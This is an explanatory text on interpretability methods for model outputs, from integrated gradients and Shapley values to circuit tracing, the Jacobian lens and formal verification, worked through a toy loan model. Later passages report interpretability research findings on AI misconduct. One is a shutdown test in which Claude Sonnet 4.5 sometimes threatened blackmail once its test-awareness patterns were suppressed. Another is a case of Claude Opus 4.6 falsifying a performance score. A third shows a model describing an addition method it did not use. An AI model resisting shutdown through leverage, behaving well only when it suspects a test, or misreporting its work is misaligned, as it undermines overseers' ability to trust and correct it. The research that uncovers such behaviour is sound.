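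The gradient can also be 0 for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the output depends only on x. The same happens to a loan applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4. The gradient for income is 0 because this person owes more than they earn, and a slightly higher income would not change the score. But an income of 6 would raise it from −6 to −2.

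### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors, who worked at Google, proposed taking the gradient at every point on a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x. Their method, integrated gradients, averages these values and multiplies the average by the change in the input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. In practice, software approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. The loan model needs only a few points because its slopes change only where one of the max expressions switches on or off.

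The debt passes 2 exactly halfway from the reference (4, 1) to the applicant, so one point from each half is enough.

| Income, debt | Gradient for income | Gradient for debt |
|---|---|---|
| 4.25, 1.5 | 2 | −2 |
| 4.75, 2.5 | 2 | −5 |
| Average | 2 | −3.5 |
| Change from the reference | +1 | +2 |
| Share | +2 | −7 |

The shares now add up to −5, as they should. Sundararajan and his co-authors call this property completeness, and it holds for nearly all neural networks.

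Income overtakes debt a third of the way along the line from the reference (3, 4), so the calculation needs one point from each third.

| Income, debt | Gradient for income | Gradient for debt |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33, 3.83 | 0 | −3 |
| 4.00, 3.50 | 2 | −5 |
| 4.67, 3.17 | 2 | −5 |
| Average | 1.33 | −4.33 |
| Change from the reference | +2 | −1 |
| Share | +2.67 | +4.33 |

Shapley values gave the same shares as integrated gradients for the reference (4, 1), but different shares, +3 and +4, for the reference (3, 4). With (4, 1), income is larger than debt in every combination of the two people's figures, so the first term is always 2·income − 2·debt. The whole formula then splits into a part that depends only on income and a part that depends only on debt, and both methods credit each part to the input it depends on.

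The first term is 0 for the person with an income of 3 and a debt of 4, who owes more than they earn, and 4 for the applicant. Both inputs contribute to this increase, but Shapley values and integrated gradients divide it differently. Shapley values switch one input at a time and average over the two orders, which gives income 3 of the 4 points and debt 1. Integrated gradients change both inputs together. Once income exceeds debt, a one-unit change in either input changes the term by 2 points. Income changes twice as much as debt, so it gets 2.67 points and debt gets 1.33. Both methods give debt another 3 points for its effect on the second term.

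Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ much more widely. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and one input rises from 0 to 1 while the other rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

They nevertheless argued that integrated gradients was uniquely suitable among methods that follow a single path, because the method gives equal shares to inputs that play identical roles. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the earlier paper's uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement theorems, each with a different set of conditions that only integrated gradients meets within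 a limited class of methods. An applicant can't use these theorems to decide whether income deserves 3 points or 2.67 without first choosing between the sets of conditions.

Integrated gradients need far fewer calculations than exact Shapley values when a model has thousands of inputs. They also avoid combining one person's income with another person's debt, which may resemble nothing in the training data. However, the points between the reference and the input can be unrealistic too, such as a photograph faded halfway to black. The choice of reference matters as much as it does for Shapley values. For object recognition, Sundararajan and his co-authors suggest a black image, for which the model's output is close to zero, but there is no obviously neutral loan applicant to use in the same way.

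Integrated gradients also satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they are built. This is sensible for dividing credit, but it means the attributions contain no information about how the network is organised inside. An analyst has to look at the activations to learn that.

### Splitting the model at an inner layer

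In *Grey-Box Techniques*, Dix treats a network as two functions, one after the other:

activations = f_low(input)

output = f_high(activations)

An analyst can then apply simpler methods to each half. The loan model splits naturally after its three max expressions. Its upper half is the weighted sum 2·h1 − 3·h2 − 10·h3, where h1, h2 and h3 are the activations, and is simple enough to read directly. In a larger network, the upper half is still complicated, so Dix suggests training a readable model, such as a decision tree, to predict the output from the activations. The readable model is a surrogate for the upper half of the network, so the analyst has to check its fidelity, as with any surrogate.

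For the lower half, the task is to find out what the activations stand for. Dix proposes grouping inputs that produce similar activations and looking for what they have in common. He also suggests comparing three cases, two from one class and one from another, to find activations that are alike in the first two and different in the third. The original applicant is A in this example:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score | Decision |
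|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refused |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Refused |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Approved |

C has the lowest income but is the only one approved. All three have the same value of h1, which measures how much more a person earns than they owe. The difference is in h2, which is positive only for debts above 20,000. The analyst can now tell the applicant that the model gave 4 points for income left over after debt and took away 3 for debt above 20,000. An attribution cannot express this, because it merges both effects of debt into one share.

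Dix compares the result to a doctor who calls a patch of skin worrying because it is "dark and irregular". The doctor may only be able to explain "irregular" with examples, but the reasoning from there to the diagnosis is explicit. Gradients can help to find the examples, because backpropagation can also calculate how each activation depends on the input. A program can then adjust an input step by step until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network.

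### Concept vectors

Single units in a large network often respond to several apparently unrelated things, and one idea may be spread over many units. A concept vector represents an idea as a direction, meaning a combination of changes in many activations. Been Kim and her colleagues at Google popularized the technique in 2018. To build a vector for "striped", an analyst collects images with and without stripes, records the activations at one layer, and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The gradient along that direction shows whether more stripiness would make the model more likely to answer "zebra".

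The simplest way to find a vector for "heavy debt" in the loan model is to subtract the average activations of applicants without heavy debts from the average of those with them. Applicants A and B, who have heavy debts, average (2, 1.5, 0), and C, who does not, has (2, 0, 0), so the vector is (0, 1.5, 0). The score's gradient with respect to the activations is (2, −3, −10), so a full step along the vector changes the score by 1.5 × −3 = −4.5.

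What a concept vector represents depends on the examples used to compute it. If all the striped images show animals on grass, the vector may partly represent grass. A network can also carry information that it never uses. Similarly, in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, the activity of some transistors correlated with a pixel's brightness without helping to set it.

### Changing an activation

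An analyst can test whether an activation affects the output by changing it during a run. If h2 goes from 1 to 0 for applicant A and everything else stays the same, the score rises from 1 to 4 and the lender approves the loan. Copying the value from C's run has the same effect. Researchers call this kind of copying "activation patching", and they use it on language models by running two similar prompts and copying some of the activations from one run into the other.

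Such an intervention identifies the cause of the refusal inside the model. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it does not show the applicant what to do, because no real applicant with a debt of 3 has an h2 of 0. Paying off 10,000 of debt would bring h2 to 0, but it would also raise h1 from 2 to 3, giving a score of 6.

An intervention on one case can also make a part of the model look useless. Removing h3 changes nothing for A, B or C, but it would add 50 points for the applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 3.

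### Circuit tracing

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method that combines these ideas to trace part of the calculation behind a language model's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method and test it on a small model with 18 layers. It has five steps:

1. Build a replacement model. Researchers train a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the original neurons. The training penalises errors and also penalises using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active for each token. Many features correspond to recognisable ideas, and researchers label them by reading texts that activate them.
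2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. The researchers add a correction wherever the features fail to match the original activations. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed. For this prompt, the output now matches exactly.
3. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from s to t is A = a_s·w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the gradient of t's input with respect to it. In the loan model, the link from h2 to A's score would be 1 × −3 = −3.
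4. Simplify the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained, but can still leave tens of thousands of links. The researchers then group related features by hand.
5. Check the graph by intervention. They strengthen or weaken groups of features in the original model and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

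The check is necessary because the replacement may compute the same output in a different way. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only 50 per cent of test cases. The match rate would have been slightly higher if the researchers had included easy cases in which the original was more than 80 per cent confident.

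Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using 30 million features. In one test, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" was also active. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated those for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have led to Sacramento.

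Interventions also gave evidence that the model sometimes planned its rhymes. Features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line of a couplet. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. Without inserting anything, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the features may not have captured the plan.

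Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did. The interventions are not perfectly natural either, since in one experiment the researchers had to insert features at about four times their usual strength before the answer changed. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

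Because step 2 fixes the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. For example, when the model supplied the opposite of "small", the graph lacked an important link between the features for "opposite" and "large" because that link ran through the attention patterns. A later post on Transformer Circuits Thread, the Anthropic team's online journal, extended the method to cover attention and confirmed some explanations that the researchers could not check before.

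Outsiders cannot draw these graphs for Claude because Anthropic does not publish the model's parameters. Anthropic has released tools that draw them for models whose parameters are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). People can also explore the graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out 36 + 59. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. In one, features for rough sizes produced an estimate near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to an answer ending in 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

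When someone asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that same conversation and again found the rough estimate and the last-digit features, but not the school method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, but learned to do addition through a separate process in training. The school method gives the right answer, so nothing in the reply would have given a reader reason to doubt it.

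The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect added the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A user would probably not have guessed that the model used addition to produce the year.

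### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, probably the most important advance of 2026 for explaining individual outputs. It gives less detail than a circuit trace but is much easier to read. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how each output responds to each input. The researchers averaged Jacobians over many positions in texts to find, for every word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to use that word later. These patterns work like concept vectors, but nobody has to collect examples for each one. An analyst can compare a model's current activations with the patterns to get a list of words that are active inside the model, even if they never appear in its answer.

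Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test that asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the calculation, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The model therefore seems to use the same internal pattern for all four questions.

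These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. In another experiment, which used a passage in Spanish, replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with "French" made the model name the wrong language, but it still continued the passage in perfect Spanish. The lens can therefore help to explain an answer that depends on intermediate conclusions, but it is much less useful for explaining grammar or simple recall.

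The summary also describes a higher-stakes case, a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered an executive's affair and the same executive's plan to shut it down. The model never used blackmail, but patterns for the words "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that the model's good behaviour depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, a dependence that researchers could not have found from its answers alone.

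Without an intervention, the words are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 once falsified a performance score, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it wrote the numbers. Anthropic takes this as a sign of the model's intentions, but the word would fit equally well if the model were only representing the kind of edit it was making. The lens is also noisy. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some text positions distort the average, and that their improved version, the J++ lens, mostly discards those positions and finds intermediate steps more reliably.

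Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work and now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning may leave out more of what led to an answer.

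### Are the original neurons readable after all?

Circuit tracing begins by replacing a model's neurons, on the assumption that they are too hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, disputes this assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He revisits a famous neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as proof that networks represent unrelated ideas in the same neuron. Cammarata concludes that it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

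If he is right, analysts could trace an output through the original model without worrying whether a replacement is faithful to it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a Qwen language model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so a trace could leave out most activations. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do, and another model used them to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage.

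That accuracy is for telling relevant passages from random text, which is easier than telling them from similar passages. A more demanding test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, and this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture a lot of what neurons do, but a chain of several imperfect descriptions could still give a poor account of an output. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay, which came out before the Qwen results. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings is understood by anyone.

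### Influence functions

All these methods explain an output by what happens when the model runs. Influence functions instead trace it back to the examples from which the model learned. They estimate how the output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. The idea comes from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017. The influence of a training example z on the output f(x) is

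I(z, x) = −∇f(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here, the gradients are with respect to the parameters, not the inputs. ∇L(z) shows how changing the parameters would change the model's error on the training example z, and ∇f(x) shows how it would change the output f(x). H contains the second derivatives of the average training error, and measures how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

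Suppose the lender's program learned only the penalty for debt above 20,000, from three past borrowers who each owed 30,000. The best-fitting penalties for their individual cases were 2, 3 and 4. Minimising the average squared error gives a penalty of 3, as in the loan model, so the applicant's score is 4 − 3 = 1.

The analyst needs three numbers to find the influence of the borrower whose case called for a penalty of 4. The applicant's score falls by 1 for each extra point of penalty, so ∇f(x) = −1. The gradient of this borrower's squared error is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, and H is 2. The influence is therefore −(−1) × ½ × (−2) = −1. Removing one of three borrowers reduces that borrower's weight by a third, so the score should rise by about 0.33. Retraining without the borrower gives a penalty of 2.5 and a score of 1.5, a rise of 0.5. The estimate is poor because the analyst removed a third of the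 data. With 1,000 borrowers, the estimate would be within about 0.1 per cent of the true change.

For a large network, the calculation is much harder. H has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need 64 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore have to approximate H. In 2023, a team at Anthropic led by Roger Grosse used an approximation on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The analyst also has to calculate a gradient for every training text that might be relevant, so a search usually covers only a selection of the data.

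Influence functions require development records as well as access to the model's parameters. An outsider with a published language model can calculate its gradients, change its activations and trace its circuits, but cannot find the training texts that influenced an answer if the developer has kept the data private. Even with the data, the formula describes the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, not of complete retraining. Retraining could change the output simply because the random seed was different.

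## What can be worked out exactly from a visible model, and at what cost?

A gradient describes how a model behaves close to one input. Someone with the parameters can also answer questions about every possible input, such as which incomes the lender would accept, and prove that the answer is complete. For the loan model, this takes a few lines of algebra. For an image classifier with a few hundred thousand units, it can take hours of computing and still leave some questions unanswered.

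### Exact counterfactuals and decision ranges

Each max expression in the loan formula is either off, in which case it gives 0, or on. Once an analyst knows which expressions are on, the formula becomes a simple weighted sum. Near the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, that sum is

s = 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 6

The simplified formula reaches the approval score of 2 at the same two counterfactuals as before, an income of 5.5 or a debt of 2.8. The algebra also proves that no smaller change to either input alone would be enough, because the formula holds for everyone whose income and debt are both within 10,000 of the applicant's.

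The parameters also reveal the full range of accepted incomes. With debt fixed at 3, there are three stretches to check.

| Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | −3 | Refused |
| 3 to 20 | 2·income − 9 | Approved from 5.5 |
| Above 20 | 191 − 8·income | Approved up to 23.625 |

The model therefore refuses incomes below 55,000 and again above 236,250. Queries would reveal the second range only if they included incomes above 236,250, and even then another refused range could lie between two of the incomes tried. The parameters rule this out, because the score follows a straight line within each stretch and a sloping line crosses 2 at most once.

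The same method, listing every combination of on and off units and solving each one, works for any network of this type. The loan model has eight combinations, one of which is impossible. A network with 60 units has more than a billion billion. Software can skip most of them, but this growth is the main reason exact answers can take so much computation.

A single decision tree is much easier to analyze. Each leaf, or end point, covers a simple block of cases, such as debts above 2 with incomes below 5.5. To find the smallest change that alters a decision, a program measures the distance from the applicant to every block with a different decision and picks the nearest. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 measurements.

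### Exact Shapley values for trees

Shapley values average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs, so query-based methods can usually only estimate them. TreeSHAP calculates them exactly for decision trees and for models that add up the results of many trees. According to Seldon's manual, it needs the model itself and not just its predictions.

The slow method goes through the tree once for every combination of known inputs, which means 2^M passes for M inputs. On each pass, the program follows the applicant's branch at questions about known inputs. It follows both branches at questions about absent inputs, weighting each branch by the share of training cases that took it.

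TreeSHAP needs only one walk because whether a combination reaches a leaf depends only on the inputs tested on the path to it. The program can therefore process together all combinations that agree on those inputs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains that the algorithm tracks the proportion of combinations that go down each branch. It tracks each size of combination separately because the Shapley formula weights sizes differently.

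For T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D questions, the running times grow in proportion to

slow way: T·L·2^M

TreeSHAP: T·L·D²

Rotterdam's fraud model had 315 variables and 500 trees with up to nine questions each, so each tree had at most ten leaves. The first formula gives a number of steps with 99 digits. The second gives 500 × 10 × 81 = 405,000 steps, which a laptop can handle in well under a second. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes an even faster algorithm.

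Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, compared TreeSHAP with query-based estimates on the records of 3,939 kidney patients, with 333 inputs. They calculated that precise query-based estimates for the whole dataset would take almost two days of processor time, or more than three years if they also covered interactions between pairs of inputs. For models of moderate size, TreeSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster and had no sampling error. Its advantage is smaller for explaining a single decision, since query-based estimates are often fast enough for that.

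An exact calculation still depends on how we define an absent input. Suppose a second lender uses a single tree. The tree gives 10 points to anyone with a debt of at most 2. People with larger debts get 10 points if their income is at least 5.5 and 0 otherwise, so the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3 gets 0. Of this lender's ten past applicants, five had debts above 2, and four of those five had incomes of at least 5.5. One of the other five had an income that high. Their average score across all ten is 9.

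TreeSHAP has two versions. The path-dependent version uses the branch shares described above. When only the applicant's debt of 3 is known, it calculates an expected score of 8 from the five past applicants with larger debts, four of whom got 10 points. The interventional version combines the applicant's debt with the incomes of all ten past applicants. Half of those incomes are at least 5.5, so the expected score is 5.

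| Known inputs | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| Debt | 8 | 5 |
| Income | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| **Share for debt** | −3 | −4.5 |
| **Share for income** | −6 | −4.5 |

Both versions are exact, and the shares add up to −9 in each. They differ because people with larger debts tend to earn more in this lender's data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions differ whenever inputs are correlated.

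The path-dependent shares also depend on the order in which the tree tests the features. If the tree tested income first but still gave everyone the same score, debt's share would be −6 and income's −3. The interventional shares would not change, but calculating them requires a reference dataset, which the lender may keep private. A model file often includes the branch shares that the path-dependent version uses.

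### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's decision, whatever the other inputs are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason for a rejection, regardless of the paper's content. Attributions divide up a score and don't provide this kind of guarantee about other cases.

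A set S of inputs is sufficient for a case x if the model makes the same decision, f(x′) = f(x), for every allowed case x′ that matches x on every input in S. Some researchers call such a set an abductive explanation.

In the loan model, an income of 25 is a sufficient reason for refusal, because even an applicant with no debt would score 0. For the original applicant, neither input is sufficient alone. With an income of 5, the applicant would be approved if they had no debt, and with a debt of 3, they would be approved if their income were 6. Only the two inputs together guarantee the refusal, so the explanation just repeats the applicant's inputs.

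Researchers therefore often limit how far the other inputs can move. The answer then depends on the limit.

| Largest allowed change in each input | Smallest sufficient reason for the refusal |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | No inputs needed |
| 1,700 | Either income or debt |
| 3,000 | Debt |
| 6,000 | Income and debt |

With a limit of 1,700, raising income gives a score of at most 1.34, and lowering debt gives at most 1.85. Doing both can give 2.19, which is enough for approval. So changing either input alone within the limit doesn't change the decision, but changing both can. An explanation of this type should state its limit, just as an attribution should state its reference input.

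### How a solver finds a sufficient reason

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Fix every input at its actual value.
2. Free one input and ask a program called a verifier whether any allowed values of the free inputs would change the decision.
3. If no values would, leave the input free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining input.

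The inputs that are still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient reason, which means freeing any one of them would break the guarantee. A smaller set may exist, because the result depends on the order in which the program tries the inputs. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) ranks the inputs by their effect on the output to choose a better order. It also tests groups of inputs together to save time.

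The verifier's task in step 2 is hard because a free input can usually take infinitely many values. Suppose an applicant with an income of 21 and a debt of 3 gets a loan with a score of 23. The verifier must check whether a debt of 3 guarantees approval for every income from 19 to 23.

It first calculates a quick lower bound on the score. The first term of the loan formula is at least 2 × (19 − 3) = 32, the second subtracts 3, and the third subtracts at most 10 × (23 − 20) = 30, so the score is at least −1. This does not prove that the score stays above 2. The bound is too low because it uses an income of 19 in the first term and 23 in the third.

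The verifier then splits the problem at an income of 20, where the third max expression starts to affect the score. The score rises from 29 to 31 between incomes of 19 and 20, then falls from 31 to 7 between 20 and 23. It stays above 2 throughout, so within these limits the debt is a sufficient reason for approval.

This method is called branch-and-bound. In practice, a verifier also searches for a counterexample, often using gradients, because a single input that changes the decision settles the question. The number of splits can double with every unit that might switch on or off, so most verifiers stop at a time limit and return "unknown". *VeriX* (2022) points out that the program can safely fix an input after an "unknown". The explanation is still sufficient, but it may include unnecessary inputs.

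### Network sizes and times in 2025 and 2026

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier methods could find minimal sufficient reasons only for networks with about 20 to 60 units. Newer methods handle much larger networks, but researchers mostly test these methods on small images of handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday objects.

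The researchers save time in different ways. Bassan and colleagues merge units that behave alike so the verifier can run on a smaller network, and they ensure that every sufficient reason for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) calculate a bound on the combined effect of many pixels and free them all at once. De Palma and colleagues reuse results from one verifier query in the next.

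| Work | Pictures | Network | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits | 20 units | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits | 100 units | 48 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | Digits | 1,400 units | 2 minutes |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Objects | 7 main layers | 32 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | Objects | 230,000 units, 17.2 million parameters | 1.8 hours |

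These times are only a rough guide, because the teams used different computers and allowed the pixels to change by different amounts. Factors other than network size also affect the time, since Bassan and colleagues needed 2.8 hours per picture for a fairly small network that recognises traffic signs.

The results for the larger networks are also weaker. On the network with 230,000 units, the standard procedure took about four hours per digit and seven hours per object. It never found a change that altered the decision, so it could not show that any pixel in its explanations was necessary. De Palma and colleagues therefore sort pixels into those that can vary safely, those that can alter the decision, and those the verifier could not classify, which took 74 minutes per digit. The average explanation contained 457 of a digit's 784 pixels, of which 207 could alter the decision and the rest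 were unclassified. The averages for this network come from only three pictures in each collection.

Exact methods ran out of time or memory on the 7-layer network in the *FAME* experiments. In a 32-minute search, the approximate method showed that 476 of the 1,024 pixels could vary, which left more than half the picture in the explanation. The paper gives a lower average of 241 pixels for its full procedure. Each pixel could change by less than 1 per cent of its brightness range, so the free pixels might matter a lot if they changed more.

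Faster methods that only sample inputs offer no such guarantee. Bassan and colleagues tested one called Anchors, which took about a second or less per picture. Its explanations were sufficient for 25 per cent of the digits, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the objects.

Developers can also choose a network that is easier to verify. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each input and adds up the results. The inputs' largest possible effects therefore add up too, which makes it much easier to decide which inputs to free. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents a method in which the number of verifier queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models in which inputs interact, as income and debt do in the first term of the loan formula.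 With a suitable structure, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs, instead of doubling with each added input. Both methods still rely on verifiers, which cannot yet handle the largest modern models.

### Why exact answers can be hard to compute

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the worst-case computing time grows with the problem's size. They generally call a problem tractable if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, as TreeSHAP's does.

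NP is a class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Deciding whether a Sudoku grid can be completed is an example, since a solution is easy to check even if it is hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

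Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether some allowed change to an input would alter a network's decision is NP-complete for networks that use the max operation. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed change by running the network. It is as hard as any problem in NP because these networks can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − a) means "not a", and max(0, a + b − 1) means "a and b". Someone could therefore build any logic puzzle into a network, and a method that always found a decision-changing input quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

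Barceló and colleagues compared three types of model with yes-or-no inputs.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs sufficient? | Tractable | Tractable | As hard as NP-complete problems |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Tractable | Probably harder than NP |
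| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs lead to approval? | Tractable | Hard counting problem | Hard counting problem |

Every question is at least as hard to answer for neural networks as for the other two models, which fits the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret. But *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) warns against assuming that readable models are always easy to explain. The table shows that a program can quickly check whether a set of inputs is sufficient for a tree's decision, but that finding the smallest such set is NP-complete.

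The last question in the table is a counting problem, which means finding how many solutions exist, not just whether one does. The count gives the probability of approval if the missing inputs are random. Researchers believe that the hardest counting problems are harder than anything in NP. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can quickly estimate the count to any desired precision for linear models, but that even such quick estimates are impossible for neural networks under standard assumptions.

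Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network involves searching through the possible sets of inputs and, for each set, through all the values the other inputs could take. Even a machine that solved NP problems instantly would probably need a long time to do this. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that the problem is equally hard for networks with continuous inputs and for explanations that limit how far inputs can change.

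Shapley values can be hard to compute even for simple models. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck et al., 2020) proves that, if the inputs are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for a decision tree but can be intractable for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

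Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) that the difficulty of computing Shapley values exactly depends on the type of model, the version of Shapley values, the distribution of the data and whether the explanation covers one output or the whole model. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that exact values are also tractable for another family of models.

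For models with many trees, the computing time also depends on whether the explanation is for a score or a decision. When a score is the sum of the trees' outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values, so TreeSHAP can process each tree separately. This shortcut fails for a yes-or-no decision, which depends on all the trees together. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that exact Shapley values for such decisions remain tractable for a small, fixed number of trees, but the computing time can grow steeply as the number rises.

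### What hardness means for a particular model

These results are about the worst case. They imply that no method can be both exact and fast for every network unless P = NP, which most researchers believe is false. A particular network may still be easy to analyse, and Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. The loan model, for example, is a neural network, but anyone can work out by hand which incomes it accepts.

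According to De Palma and colleagues, how hard a network is to verify depends mainly on how many of its units behave non-linearly. Near the loan applicant, none of the three max expressions switches on or off, so a verifier would not need to split the problem into cases. It would have more cases to check if it allowed much larger changes in income and debt. The difficulty of verifying the same network can therefore vary from one applicant to another.

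Each extra unit that might switch can double the work, which limits how much faster computers help. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 400 times as large as the largest network in the table of times. A regulator that required a provably minimal explanation for every output would in effect ban such models, at least with current verifiers.

Finding a counterfactual may take a long search, but checking it takes a single run of the model. Proving that no smaller change would work takes the most computation, and many useful explanations don't need that proof. If the lender told the applicant that a debt of 2.7 would have been enough, this would be true and useful, even though the applicant could have stopped at 2.8.

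## Do explanations get better when the inside of the model is visible?

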